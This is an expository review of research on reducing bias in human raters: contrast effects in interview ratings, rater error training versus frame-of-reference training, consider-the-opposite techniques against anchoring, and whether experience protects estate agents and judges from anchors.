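Latham and colleagues tested each group separately and reported that the untrained managers showed contrast while the other two groups did not. Comparing the groups' gaps directly is a better test of whether training worked. The workshop's gap was 3.4 points smaller than the untrained group's, with an interval of roughly 0.9 to 5.9, so the workshop very probably reduced contrast. The difference of 0.6 points between the workshop and the discussion could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore supports training over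 no training, but gives little reason to think the workshop reduced contrast more than the discussion did.

One programme also lasted nine hours and the other six. Latham and colleagues doubt that three extra hours could explain results obtained six months later, but if nine hours of training can have lasting effects, the last three may well have contributed. The untrained managers had no sessions at all, so attention from the trainers could also have contributed to the difference between trained and untrained managers.

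The contrast test used the tapes from the 1973 study. The managers had not seen them before, and in interviews afterwards, none had guessed which error each tape was testing. But both successes come from the same tapes, and Wexley worked on both studies. Tapes with a different average candidate might have produced a different result. Latham and colleagues also point out that they measured ratings in a simulation. They did not observe the managers' real interviews, where no one gives them a list of requirements just before they see the candidate.

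One result from the discussion group suggests that training can replace one error with another. To test for first impressions, the researchers showed managers a woman giving the same interview answers in different orders. Managers from the discussion group rated her 7.0 when she started badly and finished well, and 4.7 when she started well and finished badly. Unlike the untrained managers, they gave too much weight to the end of the interview. According to the trainers, this group had dismissed the first-impression error as too obvious for any experienced manager to make, and had hardly discussed it. Latham and colleagues suggest that the managers then overcorrected to prove their point.

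### Fewer errors without better ratings

Psychologists call programmes like these rater error training, because they teach people to recognise and avoid specific errors. In the 1970s, researchers commonly assumed that ratings with fewer errors must be more accurate. Stamoulis (1990), in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training*, reviews the evidence that undermined this assumption. Before 1981, only three published studies of error training had compared ratings with an independent measure of quality. None found that training improved accuracy, and one found that it reduced accuracy.

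In *Effects of Rater Training* (1980), Bernardin and Pence trained students to avoid halo and leniency (the tendency to give everyone high ratings). The trained students made fewer of these errors, but their ratings were further from the target scores than those of untrained students. Bernardin and Pence concluded that the students had learned to give lower marks and to vary each person's marks more from one quality to another, but had not become better judges of performance.

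Suppose an employee deserves 7 for planning, 7 for reliability and 6 for communication. An untrained rater who likes her gives 7 for all three. The identical marks look like halo, but their average error is only a third of a point. After a course on halo and leniency, the rater spreads the marks out and gives 8, 6 and 4. These marks look more discriminating and are lower on average, but their average error is 1.33 points.

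Researchers usually identify halo and leniency from patterns in the scores, but good judges can produce the same patterns. A competent employee may be good at most parts of the job, and most of a firm's staff may deserve high ratings, since firms try to hire good workers and poor ones tend to leave. A rater who has learned to avoid these patterns will therefore mark some people wrongly.

Borman tested error training with 123 students in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979), using a programme adapted from the managers' workshop. The training reduced halo but did not make the ratings more accurate. In *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (1989), Murphy and Balzer combined data from ten studies with 1,096 participants and found an average correlation of 0.05 between measures of rater error and measures of accuracy. Scores for halo, leniency or bunching marks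 together therefore barely predict a rater's accuracy. Murphy and Balzer advise against using such scores as a substitute for measuring accuracy.

In a more recent experiment, trainees learned about rating errors and remembered what they had learned, but their ratings did not become more accurate. Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, gave 19 psychology students a course on these errors. Their average score on a test about the errors rose from 2.7 to 7.7 out of 10, and was still 7.4 a month later. The students also rated an office worker shown on video, using a nine-point scale. Before the course, their ratings differed from the experts' by an average of 0.7 points, and afterwards by 0.8.

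Error training, which teaches raters to avoid halo and leniency, usually seems to leave accuracy about the same and occasionally lowers it. Borman found no improvement, and Rosales Sánchez and colleagues found almost no change. Stamoulis describes a 1988 study by Hedge and Kavanagh in which university supervisors became less accurate on one measure after error training.

### Whether the objection applies to contrast

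Contrast can be shown more directly than halo and leniency, which are often inferred from suspicious patterns of scores. In the managers' experiment, the same candidate averaged 3.0 or 6.5 depending on which candidates came before him. He could not deserve both, so at least one average was wrong, and removing the gap removes a real error. The ratings as a whole might still be no better if training added other errors.

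The managers' results can illustrate this, although Latham and colleagues had no expert score for the average candidate and so could not measure accuracy. Suppose he deserved a 5. For each group, the average squared error across the two orders is then the sum of three parts:

average squared error = (gap ÷ 2)² + (group's average rating − 5)² + spread²

The first part is error from contrast, the second is error from being too harsh or too generous overall, and the third is error from disagreement among managers who saw the same tapes.

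| Training | Error from contrast | Error from harshness or generosity | Error from disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.06 | 0.06 | 3.70 |
| Group discussion | 0.12 | 0.56 | 6.17 |
| Workshop | 0.00 | 0.72 | 3.92 |

The total is about 6.8 for the untrained managers, 6.9 for the discussion group and 4.6 for the workshop group. The discussion removed nearly all the contrast effect, but its managers disagreed with one another more, so on this assumption they were no more accurate than the untrained managers. The workshop removed the contrast effect without increasing disagreement much, so its managers were more accurate.

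These totals depend heavily on the rating the candidate deserved. If he deserved a 4, the workshop group would have been too generous, and its total error would have been 7.3, the same as the untrained group's. The amount of disagreement is also uncertain because there were so few managers. An 80% smaller contrast effect is therefore compatible with no gain in accuracy, though the calculation cannot establish how accurate any group was.

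Even after the workshop, a candidate's rating depended a good deal on which manager gave it. The workshop group's ratings had a standard deviation of about two points, so two managers who saw the same candidate in the same order would typically have differed by more than two points. Removing contrast effects does not reduce this disagreement; for that, raters need to agree on what good performance looks like.

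### Teaching a shared standard

In 1981 Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training, which aims to make raters accurate instead of warning them about particular errors. Raters learn to replace their own standards with a shared one set by the organisation. As Stamoulis describes it, trainees first read a job description and discuss what the job requires. They then read three accounts of employees whose performance is outstanding, average or unsatisfactory, rate each one, and write down their reasons. The trainer announces the correct ratings, explains them, and leads a discussion of any differences.

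Cesare and Dickinson (1995), in *The Effects of Rater Training and Practice and Feedback*, describe such a course in detail. Their trainees rated people in role-played interviews on how well they analysed a problem, how well they solved it, and how sensitive they were to the other person. The trainer first explained these three qualities and went through a checklist of behaviours for each. To set the standards, the trainer then read out an example of behaviour at every point on a five-point scale for each quality and explained why it belonged there. The trainees next watched a demonstration tape and learned its target scores and the reasons for them. Those who also practised rated further tapes, compared their ratings with the target scores, and discussed which behaviours on the tape justified those scores.

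The same method would suit essay markers. The trainer might hand out essays that a panel had given 3, 6 and 9, but keep the marks hidden until the markers had given their own. A marker who gave the middle essay a 5 would then learn that the panel had given it a 6, and that its clear argument had counted for more than its dull opening. The marker would get a better idea of what a 6 means and evidence of how far their standard differed from the panel's.

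Frame-of-reference training overlaps a good deal with the managers' workshop, which also included practice, feedback and advice to rate against a fixed standard. Bernardin and Buckley suggested using the workshop's format. The main difference is that raters in error training learn from feedback whether they made a particular mistake, while raters in frame-of-reference training learn what score the performance deserves and why. Treating the managers' results as evidence for error training alone is therefore misleading, at least for contrast effects.

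### How much accuracy improves

In these studies the target scores usually come from experts. In *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1977), Borman had 14 expert judges rate videotaped performances and used their average rating as the true score. The experts agreed closely, with a typical correlation of 0.97. Close agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because experts who all watch the tapes in the same order may all show the same contrast effect, and the true scores will then include it.

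Cesare and Dickinson had 99 students rate seven people the day after training, and compared the ratings with target scores. Students who had received frame-of-reference training were the most accurate, ahead of both untrained students and those whose trainer had modelled the process by thinking aloud. In the 2019 experiment by Rosales Sánchez and colleagues, a course that combined frame-of-reference training with lessons on the parts of the job reduced the gap between students' and experts' ratings from 0.6 points to 0.4, and to 0.2 a month later. However, they grouped people by when they were available, and the courses lasted from two to thirteen hours, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

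Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give a better idea of the average effect. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues report the main figures from both. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) found that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) included over four times as many studies and found an improvement of 0.50 standard deviations. If accuracy scores follow a bell curve, the average trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters on the first estimate, and about 69% on the second. The second estimate deserves more trust because it draws on more studies, and it is still a substantial effect for a course that often lasts less than a day.

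The size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure accuracy. Roch and colleagues found the largest gains on Borman's measure of differential accuracy. Stamoulis explains that this measure is based on correlations, so it ignores how far the ratings are from the target scores. A marker who gives every essay two marks too few would get a perfect score on it. That may not matter when ranking people, but it matters a great deal when there is a pass mark.

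Newer research has less consistent results. Wirz, Melchers and colleagues compared three ways to improve ratings of presentations in a simulated selection procedure with 383 candidates. Training had a stronger effect on accuracy than either the size of the rating team or the raters' professional background. In medical education, however, *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) found that training had inconsistent effects on scores across 20 studies, most of which used frame-of-reference methods to align examiners' standards.

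### Which part of the training matters

The evidence is mixed on whether practice with feedback explains these gains. In 1980, Bernardin and Pence tested an early version of frame-of-reference training, with a 45-minute lecture and discussion but no practice. Students who took it were more accurate than those who took error training, but no more accurate than those with no training. In 1984, McIntyre, Smith and Hassett gave a 30-minute course with one practice tape and feedback, and their trainees were more accurate than the untrained group.

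Cesare and Dickinson tested the effect of practice by giving people zero, one or three practice tapes. More practice did not make ratings more accurate. However, everyone in the frame-of-reference groups had already watched a demonstration tape with its target scores, so even those given no practice tapes had seen one worked example. The result may mean only that further examples added little.

McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, came to almost the opposite conclusion. They separated the teaching from the practice and used a stricter control group than earlier studies had. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback increased the improvement. The teaching increased agreement among raters but did not make them more accurate than the control group. This is evidence against the theory behind frame-of-reference training, that learning the standard is what helps.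 It also casts doubt on some earlier results because, as Stamoulis notes, several studies gave practice and feedback only to the frame-of-reference group, or gave that group more time.

Together, these studies support including practice and feedback in a course, but they do not establish how much is needed. Of the course's components, a lecture on standards has the weakest support when used alone, much like a lecture on biases.

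Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, tested error training, accuracy training (which teaches the standard), and a combination of the two with 108 raters. Error training reduced halo but did not make ratings more accurate, while accuracy training did. Raters who received both did worse than those who received only accuracy training, perhaps because advice to spread out their marks interfered with what they had learned about the standard.

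Rosales Sánchez and colleagues found no such harm. Students who took their combined course on errors, observation and standards rated about as accurately as those who had learned only about the job and its standards. In a second study with 42 employees, the combined course reduced the average distance from the experts' rating of the main tasks from 0.7 to 0.4, and to 0.2 a month later. The untrained group's distance fell from 1.1 to 0.9 and stayed there. This research and the study that found harm differed in the errors they covered, their length and their measures of accuracy, so a course designer cannot assume that lessons on errors are either harmful or harmless.

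It is also unclear who needs the training. Bernardin and Buckley meant it for raters whose standards differed from the organisation's, reasoning that others would learn nothing new. Stamoulis tested this by comparing raters with unusual standards to raters with typical ones. The training made ratings more accurate and more consistent overall, but he did not find that raters with unusual standards gained more in accuracy. This evidence gives no good reason to train only raters with unusual standards.

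### What this means for contrast

Neither meta-analysis measured contrast. Woehr and Huffcutt looked at halo, leniency, and the accuracy of ratings and observation, and Roch and colleagues looked at different kinds of accuracy. The research therefore shows that frame-of-reference training improves ratings, but not whether it stops one item from affecting the score of the next.

Silverman and Wexley (1987), in *The Selection Interview*, define contrast as rating applicants against one another "rather than against an established standard of excellence". Frame-of-reference training teaches raters to use such a standard, so it should reduce contrast effects. The training should help most where contrast changes only how raters use the scale, and less where contrast changes their impression of the performance itself.

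Stamoulis's accuracy measures give some indirect evidence on whether training reduces contrast. He divided accuracy into the four parts that Lee Cronbach defined in 1955. One is whether a rater's marks are too high or too low overall. Another, differential elevation, is whether the rater correctly judges how far each person's general level is above or below the others'. The other two are how well the rater judges the group's strengths and weaknesses, and each individual's. Contrast would mostly damage differential elevation, because it moves a person's whole evaluation up or down. Frame-of-reference training improved differential elevation, which could mean that it reduced contrast, or only that raters became better at telling good performers from poor ones.

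Accuracy can also improve while an apparent bias gets worse. In Hedge and Kavanagh's study, supervisors who received a form of frame-of-reference training became slightly more accurate, but their ratings showed more halo. Stamoulis attributes both changes to the shared standards, which made the ratings less varied. A researcher who measured only halo would have concluded that the training failed.

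Researchers could test whether frame-of-reference training reduces contrast by giving it to only some raters, then giving all of them the contrast test that the managers took. If experts who had seen no other candidate first also set a target score for the average candidate, the researchers could measure the accuracy of the ratings as well as the remaining contrast. Trainers could use the same method for practice by giving markers two essays of the same standard, one after an essay scored 9 and the other after an essay scored 3, and then showing them the panel's mark for each.

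## Teaching people to argue against the anchor

Practice with feedback requires items that a panel has already scored. Consider-the-opposite is a simpler technique, in which judges list reasons why an anchor, or their own first answer, may be wrong. For example, a marker who sees a colleague's 9 on the cover sheet would list two or three reasons why 9 may be wrong before giving a mark.

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, attributed several biases to people's failure to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs, a failure first noted by Francis Bacon. Considering such possibilities reduced bias when people took in new evidence on social issues and when they tested their impressions of someone's personality.

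Arguing against the anchor should also reduce anchoring if anchors work by making people selectively recall facts that agree with them. A rater who looks for faults in an essay recalls its muddled third paragraph as well as its good opening, so the mark reflects both. Extra knowledge or time may not have this effect. Mussweiler and colleagues cite findings that people anchor more when they have more information about the target, and that an anchor still affects estimates a week later.

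*Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) describes an early test by Chapman and Johnson. People considered whether the chance of a Republican winning the next presidential election was higher or lower than the last two digits of their social security number. The number did not significantly affect the estimates of people who then gave a reason that contradicted it, such as why a Republican would lose if the number was high. It still affected the estimates of people who gave a reason that agreed with it, or no reason.

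### Pricing a ten-year-old car

Mussweiler and Strack tested the technique on 60 car mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years in the job. An experimenter arrived at each workplace in a 1987 Opel Kadett and asked whether a small dent was worth fixing, given the car's value. After the expert had inspected the car, the experimenter mentioned that he thought it should sell for about 5,000 German marks to some experts and 2,800 to others. He then asked whether that figure was too high or too low.

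Half the experts gave their own price straight away. The experimenter first told the other half that a friend thought the figure was too high (or too low, if it was 2,800), and asked them for arguments against the figure.

| Price the owner suggested | Experts' estimate without counter-arguments | Experts' estimate after counter-arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
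| Gap | 1,043 | 347 |

The counter-arguments reduced the gap by two thirds. But each group had only 15 experts, and the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about 20 to 1,370 marks for the reduction. The technique probably helped, but the size of its effect is very uncertain.

Whether arguing against the anchor made the estimates more accurate depends on which price the experts had in mind. Another expert had valued the car at 3,300 marks if the owner sold it to a dealer, and at 4,500 if he bought it from one. Compared with 3,300, the two group averages were off by a mean of 522 marks without counter-arguments and 344 with them. Compared with 4,500, they were off by 1,459 and 1,544. Every group's average was below 4,500, so if that was the right price, the high anchor had moved estimates closer to it, and arguing against that anchor reversed some of the improvement.

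It is also uncertain whether the experts' own arguments changed their estimates. Mussweiler and Strack point out that experts who found more reasons against the high price tended to give lower estimates. But the correlation was only −0.39 among 15 people, which could easily be due to chance, and there was no such link for the low price. Experts may also have lowered their estimates simply because they heard that the friend found 5,000 marks too high.

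### Arguments as a push in one direction

A second experiment by Mussweiler and Strack avoided the problem with the friend. They asked 31 students in Würzburg how likely it was that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election, and that Oskar Lafontaine would be the opposition's candidate. For each question, the students first compared the probability with 20% or 80%, which the researchers said they had picked at random. One group then listed three arguments that the event would happen, another listed three that it would not, and the rest listed none.

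The table shows how far the average estimate was above or below the overall average for the question, in standard deviations.

| Arguments listed | After 80% | After 20% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | −0.39 | 0.76 |
| That it would happen | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| That it would not happen | −0.26 | −0.67 | 0.41 |

Arguments that the event would happen raised the estimates, and arguments that it would not happen lowered them, whichever anchor the students had seen. The size of the anchoring effect did not differ reliably between the groups. The arguments therefore seem to have shifted the estimates without reducing the anchor's influence.

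Arguing against an anchor can push estimates too far the other way. Students who argued against the high anchor gave estimates averaging −0.26, while those who argued against the low one averaged 0.12. The high anchor went with lower estimates, which is the reverse of anchoring. With about ten students in each group, this could be chance, but warnings sometimes produce the same kind of overcorrection.

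Mussweiler and Strack consider the technique easier than correcting by guesswork, because judges don't need to know the direction or size of the bias. A visible anchor does give judges something definite to argue against, but how far they adjust depends on how many reasons they find and how convincing those are, so they can still correct too little or too much. Mussweiler and Strack accept that the technique can make an accurate judgement worse. If the colleague's 9 was correct, a marker who lists the essay's faults will probably mark it too low.

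The technique may be useful even if the doubts about selective recall are justified, because thinking of reasons against a high number should lower an estimate whatever caused the anchoring. Its success is therefore only weak evidence for the theory that inspired it.

### Arguing against last year's rating

*Designing to Debias* (Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger experiment with a task closer to what raters do. The participants were 1,221 public employees in the United Kingdom, about a third of them managers. They rated a fictional employee's performance from 0 to 100 after seeing a high or low rating from the previous year. Some first had to type two reasons why the earlier rating was inappropriate, and the question specified whether to argue that it was too high or too low.

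| Last year's rating | New rating without reasons | New rating after two reasons |
|---|---|---|
| High | 88.24 | 81.56 |
| Low | 69.69 | 71.73 |
| Gap | 18.55 | 9.83 |

The two reasons reduced the gap by 47%. With about 300 people in each group, this estimate is much more precise than the one for the car. The confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 6.7 to 10.7 points, so the technique clearly reduced the effect but left much of it in place. The participants also set a deadline for answering citizens' emails, and the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups fell by about 31%, from 20.0 days to 13.8.

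Most of the change in the performance ratings came from people who had seen the high rating. The ratings they gave fell by almost seven points, while those from people who had seen the low rating rose by only two. An organisation that used the technique would therefore lower its average rating as well as weaken the influence of the previous year's rating.

The experiment cannot show whether the new ratings were more accurate, because the fictional employee had no correct rating. Last year's rating may also be evidence about this year's performance, since someone who did well last year is more likely than average to do well again. A fair rater with little other information should therefore give the old rating some weight. Participants gave it less weight after typing their reasons, but Nagtegaal and colleagues could not measure how much weight it deserved.

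Nagtegaal and colleagues asked for only two reasons because longer lists can backfire. They cite a 2002 study by Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker on hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that one had expected it. Listing two reasons reduced this bias, but listing ten did not. People who struggle to find a tenth reason against an anchor may conclude that the anchor was right. When Nagtegaal and colleagues tested their question on six people, most found two reasons easily but needed longer for a third.

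### From a prompt to a habit

In these experiments, the researchers asked for counter-arguments at the right moment. Raters at work would have to remember to look for them, unless their employer built the question into the rating form. Adame tested training in the technique in 2016. Nagtegaal and colleagues cite his study as evidence that consider-the-opposite can work online, with no researcher present, if it is part of training, but they give no figures from it. Their own participants had no training, so a question on the form may be enough.

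Most other research on training has used short courses that cover several biases at once. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested two such courses for an American intelligence research agency. Their second experiment covered anchoring, representativeness (judging probability by resemblance to a typical case) and projection (assuming that other people think as one does).

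Some participants watched a 30-minute video that defined each bias, gave examples, and suggested remedies, such as considering other anchors and looking for evidence on the other side. The others played a computer game for about an hour in which they cleared their employer of a criminal charge. Players had to make decisions that tended to bring out the biases. After each level, they learned how biased they had been, read about the same remedies, and answered practice questions. Those who gave biased answers got extra questions, up to 16 in total.

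Of the 238 people who completed the laboratory session, 156 played the game and 82 watched the video. All took a test of the three biases before the training and another right after it, and 192 took a third test online 12 weeks later. The table shows the reduction in anchoring since the first test, in standard deviations.

| Course | Straight after | 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.80 | 0.66 |
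| Game | 0.70 | 0.63 |

Both courses seem to have reduced anchoring substantially, and most of the improvement lasted. The game was no better than the other course against anchoring, although it took twice as long and gave personal feedback. It did work better against projection, and against all three biases in the first experiment, which did not include anchoring. The usefulness of feedback therefore seems to depend on the bias. It may also depend on the content of the feedback, since the interviewer workshop gave feedback on accuracy, while the game mainly taught players how biased they had been.

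Remembering what the biases are does not seem to explain the lasting improvement. Immediately after the course, the video group scored 74 out of 100 on recognising the three biases and the game group scored 63, yet anchoring fell by about the same amount in both groups. Twelve weeks later, the video group's recognition score had dropped to 52, compared with 39 before the course, but most of the reduction in anchoring remained.

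### How much the anchoring results are worth

Both groups took a course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests repeatedly. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes a study by Rhodes and colleagues in which people who watched a video unrelated to biases were less biased eight weeks later than just after watching it, though they had improved less than people who played the training games.

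Korteling and colleagues' more serious objection is that people who showed anchoring on one question often did not show it on the next. The usual measure of consistency, which normally runs from 0 to 1, was between 0.52 and 0.62 for these questions. Morewedge and colleagues had aimed for at least 0.7 when they built the scales for their first experiment. Korteling and colleagues therefore call the anchoring results "meaningless".

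That goes too far. An inconsistent test measures any one person's bias poorly, but random noise in the answers makes an average improvement harder to detect and does not create one. The drop in the average score still needs an explanation, and training is a plausible one. It is unclear what the drop means, though, because a test whose answers are only weakly related to one another may not measure a single tendency that a course could reduce. And because the scores measured only bias, they don't show whether trained people's estimates came closer to the truth.

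Other courses have had mixed results with anchoring. Lee, Dunbar and colleagues (2016), in *Training Anchoring and Representativeness Bias Mitigation through a Digital Game*, compared a game, a slideshow and a combination of the two. According to Korteling and colleagues, neither the game nor the slideshow alone reduced anchoring, but the combination did, and the effect was still present four weeks later. Aczel and colleagues trained 154 people on a range of biases, including anchoring, and four weeks later found no significant improvement on any single bias.

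### Whether the training carries over

Raters need training that works when they judge real essays or candidates, not just when they take a test of bias. Korteling and colleagues looked for studies that measured bias at least two weeks after training, or that secretly tested trainees in a realistic setting outside the course. Of the 52 articles they screened, 12 qualified, and only one, by Sellier and colleagues in 2019, included a valid test outside the course.

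Sellier and colleagues used the game from Morewedge's first experiment, which teaches players to resist confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. Up to 52 days after playing, students worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, without knowing that it tested the training. Korteling and colleagues report that trained students were 19% less likely than untrained ones to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis.

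This is encouraging, because looking for evidence against a hypothesis is very similar to looking for reasons against an anchor. Korteling and colleagues are more sceptical and suspect that the students had learned a specific trick. They also treat the 19% as the share of students who benefited, although it is the difference in how likely the two groups were to choose badly. The case had no anchor and the students did not score a series of items, so the study cannot show that a course on anchoring would improve marking.

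Korteling and colleagues conclude that there is not enough evidence that such training helps people make better decisions in real life. They searched for articles on "debiasing" and "bias mitigation", and the 12 they kept do not include the managers' workshop on interview errors. The managers were tested after six months, twice the longest interval in the review, but that test doesn't establish what happens at work either. Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, in a review for the *Journal of Management*, likewise note that researchers have paid less attention to reducing biases in organisations than to the harm those biases do.

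### Arguing when there is no number

Nobody appears to have tested consider-the-opposite on contrast between successive items. A marker who finds an essay dull after reading a brilliant one has only an impression to argue against, not a number, and that impression feels like a fact about the essay.

The technique could still work if, as Mussweiler suggests, contrast arises when judges look for differences between the target and the item before it. Markers would list the strengths an essay shares with a brilliant one before it, or the weaknesses it shares with a poor one. Haar's experiments give some indirect support, since priming graders to look for similarities encouraged assimilation. But if contrast only changes what markers mean by a "6", they may already see the essay's strengths, and listing those strengths would not help them judge what a 6 is.

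The direction of the correction is also a problem, as it was for warnings. Suppose the two markers from earlier, one prone to contrast and the other to assimilation, each mark an essay worth 6. Suppose also that listing two strengths adds 0.6 to a mark and listing two weaknesses subtracts 0.6, in line with the simple shift that Mussweiler and Strack found. Both markers list the essay's strengths if they gave the previous essay a 9, and its weaknesses if they gave the previous essay a 3.

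| Previous score | Marker prone to contrast | The same marker after listing | Marker prone to assimilation | The same marker after listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 4.8 |

The instruction corrects the first marker's error and doubles the second's. A board could avoid having to know the direction of each marker's bias by asking everyone for one strength and one weakness. But if the two reasons are equally strong, they will cancel out and leave both markers as biased as before. Asking for both would then help only if it gave markers a fuller picture of the essay and so reduced the influence of their first impression. An experiment could test this by giving markers the same essay after a strong or a weak one and asking them for strengths, weaknesses, both or neither.

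### The cost in time

Neither Mussweiler and Strack nor Nagtegaal and colleagues report how long people took to produce their counter-arguments. The time hardly matters for a manager who rates ten employees a year, but each marker in the Chinese university entrance examination gave about 330 scores a day. If writing two reasons took a minute per score, each marker would need another five and a half hours a day. Even a ten-second pause to think of one reason would add nearly an hour.

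A course takes only 30 or 60 minutes, but if it works by teaching people to stop and look for counter-arguments, they still have to do that extra work each time they make a judgement. Tired markers might also fall back on stock phrases such as "could be better organised", which would fit any essay.

An examination board could save time by asking second markers for reasons only when their colleague's mark is near a grade boundary. This would be safer than asking only those whose score is close to their colleague's, because the second marker's own score would not decide who has to give reasons. Markers who agree with a colleague are the likeliest to have followed the anchor, but two competent markers will often agree because they are both right, and questioning them for agreeing would push their scores apart.

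## What experience and expertise change

Many organisations rely on experience rather than training or warnings. A marker with 20 years in the job has read thousands of essays, so one brilliant essay should affect their marking less than it would a beginner's. But "experience" can mean several things, and they don't all give the same reason to expect less bias.

Experience can mean knowledge of the subject, such as what an estate agent knows about local prices. It can also mean having made many ratings, either in earlier sessions (prior experience) or in the present one (within-sequence experience). Or it can mean having made ratings with feedback, where raters find out how close they came to an independent measure of quality. Weather forecasters get such feedback every day, but a marker can work for decades without it.

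### What each kind of experience should do

Knowledge should reduce anchoring if it narrows the range of answers that seem reasonable. Suppose a beginner could defend any mark from 4 to 8 for an essay, while an expert could defend only 5.5 to 6.5. If both start from a colleague's mark and adjust it only to the nearest mark they could defend, that anchor can shift the beginner's mark by up to four points but the expert's by only one. If anchoring works through selective recall instead, expertise may help less, because an expert has more facts to recall in support of the anchor.

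Under range-frequency theory, a large number of past ratings should reduce contrast. An essay that ranks exactly in the middle of five has a frequency value of 2/4, or 0.5. If the marker then reads a brilliant essay, that value falls to 2/5, or 0.4. With equal weight on range and frequency, and no change in the range, the mark falls by 0.45 on the ten-point scale. If the marker instead has 101 essays in mind, the same brilliant essay lowers the mark by only 0.02. The effect is this small only if the marker compares the essay with all 101, not just the last few.

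Raters can learn the direction and size of their own bias only from feedback. Without it, a biased marker who gives 10,000 marks is mostly practising biased marking. The feedback also has to come from a measure that the source of the bias has not influenced, and it does not always do so.

### Estate agents and listing prices

Estate agents have all three kinds of experience, since they know the local market, value many houses and later see what the houses sell for. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) cites a 1987 study in which Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale tested whether this experience protects agents from anchoring. Agents and students inspected and valued a real house. They all received the same information except for the listing price, which Northcraft and Neale varied.

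| Listing price | Agents' average valuation | Students' average valuation |
|---|---|---|
| $65,900 | $67,811 | $63,571 |
| $83,900 | $75,190 | $72,196 |
| Gap of $18,000 | $7,379 | $8,625 |

The agents' valuations moved by 41% of the difference in listing price and the students' by 48%, so the agents were almost as biased as the students, who had never sold a house.

The agents may still have been more accurate. The midpoint between the two listing prices is $74,900. If that was the house's true value, the agents' two average estimates were off by about $3,700 on average, and the students' by about $7,000. The students valued the house too low whichever price they saw, while the agents had a better idea of what such houses cost. Expertise can thus improve accuracy while leaving most of the bias in place.

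The feedback agents get may be part of the problem. An agent who values a house close to its listing price will often see it sell for a similar amount, which seems to confirm the valuation even though the listing price has probably influenced the buyer too. Rachlinski and colleagues note that the starting point of a negotiation pulls the final outcome towards it, even when the starting point is meaningless.

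A later field experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, also compared agents with students. The agents' valuations moved by 67% of the difference between the high and low list prices. A list price is usually evidence of a house's value, so agents may have good reason to give it some weight in their daily work, but in these studies they also gave weight to prices that researchers had made up.

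### Judges and random sentencing demands

A random number is not evidence, so it allows a stricter test. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, gave German legal professionals the file of a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. In one experiment, described in Englich's *Blind or Biased?* (2006), judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read the case and the relevant law. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, along with a statement that the number was random. Their sentences averaged about six months after the high demand and about four after the low one.

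The researchers worried that some participants might not have believed the statement, so in another experiment they asked junior lawyers to produce the demand themselves by throwing a pair of dice loaded to total three or nine. The average sentence was 5.3 months after a three and 7.8 months after a nine. When asked whether the number was relevant to their decision, 79% of the lawyers said it was not.

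Neither length of service nor experience in criminal law reduced the anchoring effect. Across several studies by Englich and her colleagues, experienced judges differed from junior lawyers mainly in feeling much more certain about sentences that were just as biased. This could make the bias harder to correct, because a judge who feels certain has less reason to reconsider.

Rachlinski and colleagues found similar effects when more than 600 trial judges in three countries decided hypothetical cases. Judges awarded more compensation when they knew of a legal cap on awards, and their sentences varied with the order in which they saw the cases. Rachlinski and colleagues still accept, based on earlier research, that experience reduces anchoring without eliminating it. Their view is more optimistic than Englich's, but both hold that experienced professionals remain biased.

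None of these experiments could measure accuracy directly, because the cases had no correct sentence. This may also explain why experience helps judges so little. A judge might learn that a higher court has overturned a sentence, but never whether four months would have been better than six.

### Where knowledge does help

Other studies have found that people who know more are less prone to anchoring, including four reported in *Knowledge matters* (Smith, Windschitl and Bruchmann, 2013). In one, people with greater knowledge showed smaller anchoring effects, whether they rated their own knowledge or took a test. In another, people from the United States and India tended to show less anchoring on questions about their own country than about the other. In a third, people were less influenced by anchors on the subjects they knew best.

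In these three comparisons, some other difference between well-known and little-known subjects could explain the result. In the remaining study, however, the researchers gave some participants information to increase their knowledge, and this reduced the anchoring effect. Knowledge itself therefore seems to reduce anchoring. Wilson and colleagues had also found less anchoring among students who said they knew more about the subject.

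*Exploring the relationship between knowledge and anchoring effects* (Smith, 2011) reports that the type of knowledge matters as well as the amount, although the results of the dissertation's last study did not fit those of the first three. Knowing how items rank is different from knowing their usual range of values. Someone may know that Germany has more people than France but have no idea how many people either country has, and so have no defence against an anchor of 250 million. Someone who knows that large European countries mostly have between 20 and 140 million people can see that the anchor is too high.

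People can acquire this knowledge in everyday life, for example by shopping. *What have I just done?* cites a 2003 study by Mussweiler and Englich on price estimates in Germany during the change from the mark to the euro. People showed less anchoring in a currency once they had more experience with prices in it. Prices are good feedback because shoppers see correct ones every day, and those prices don't depend on the shoppers' own guesses.

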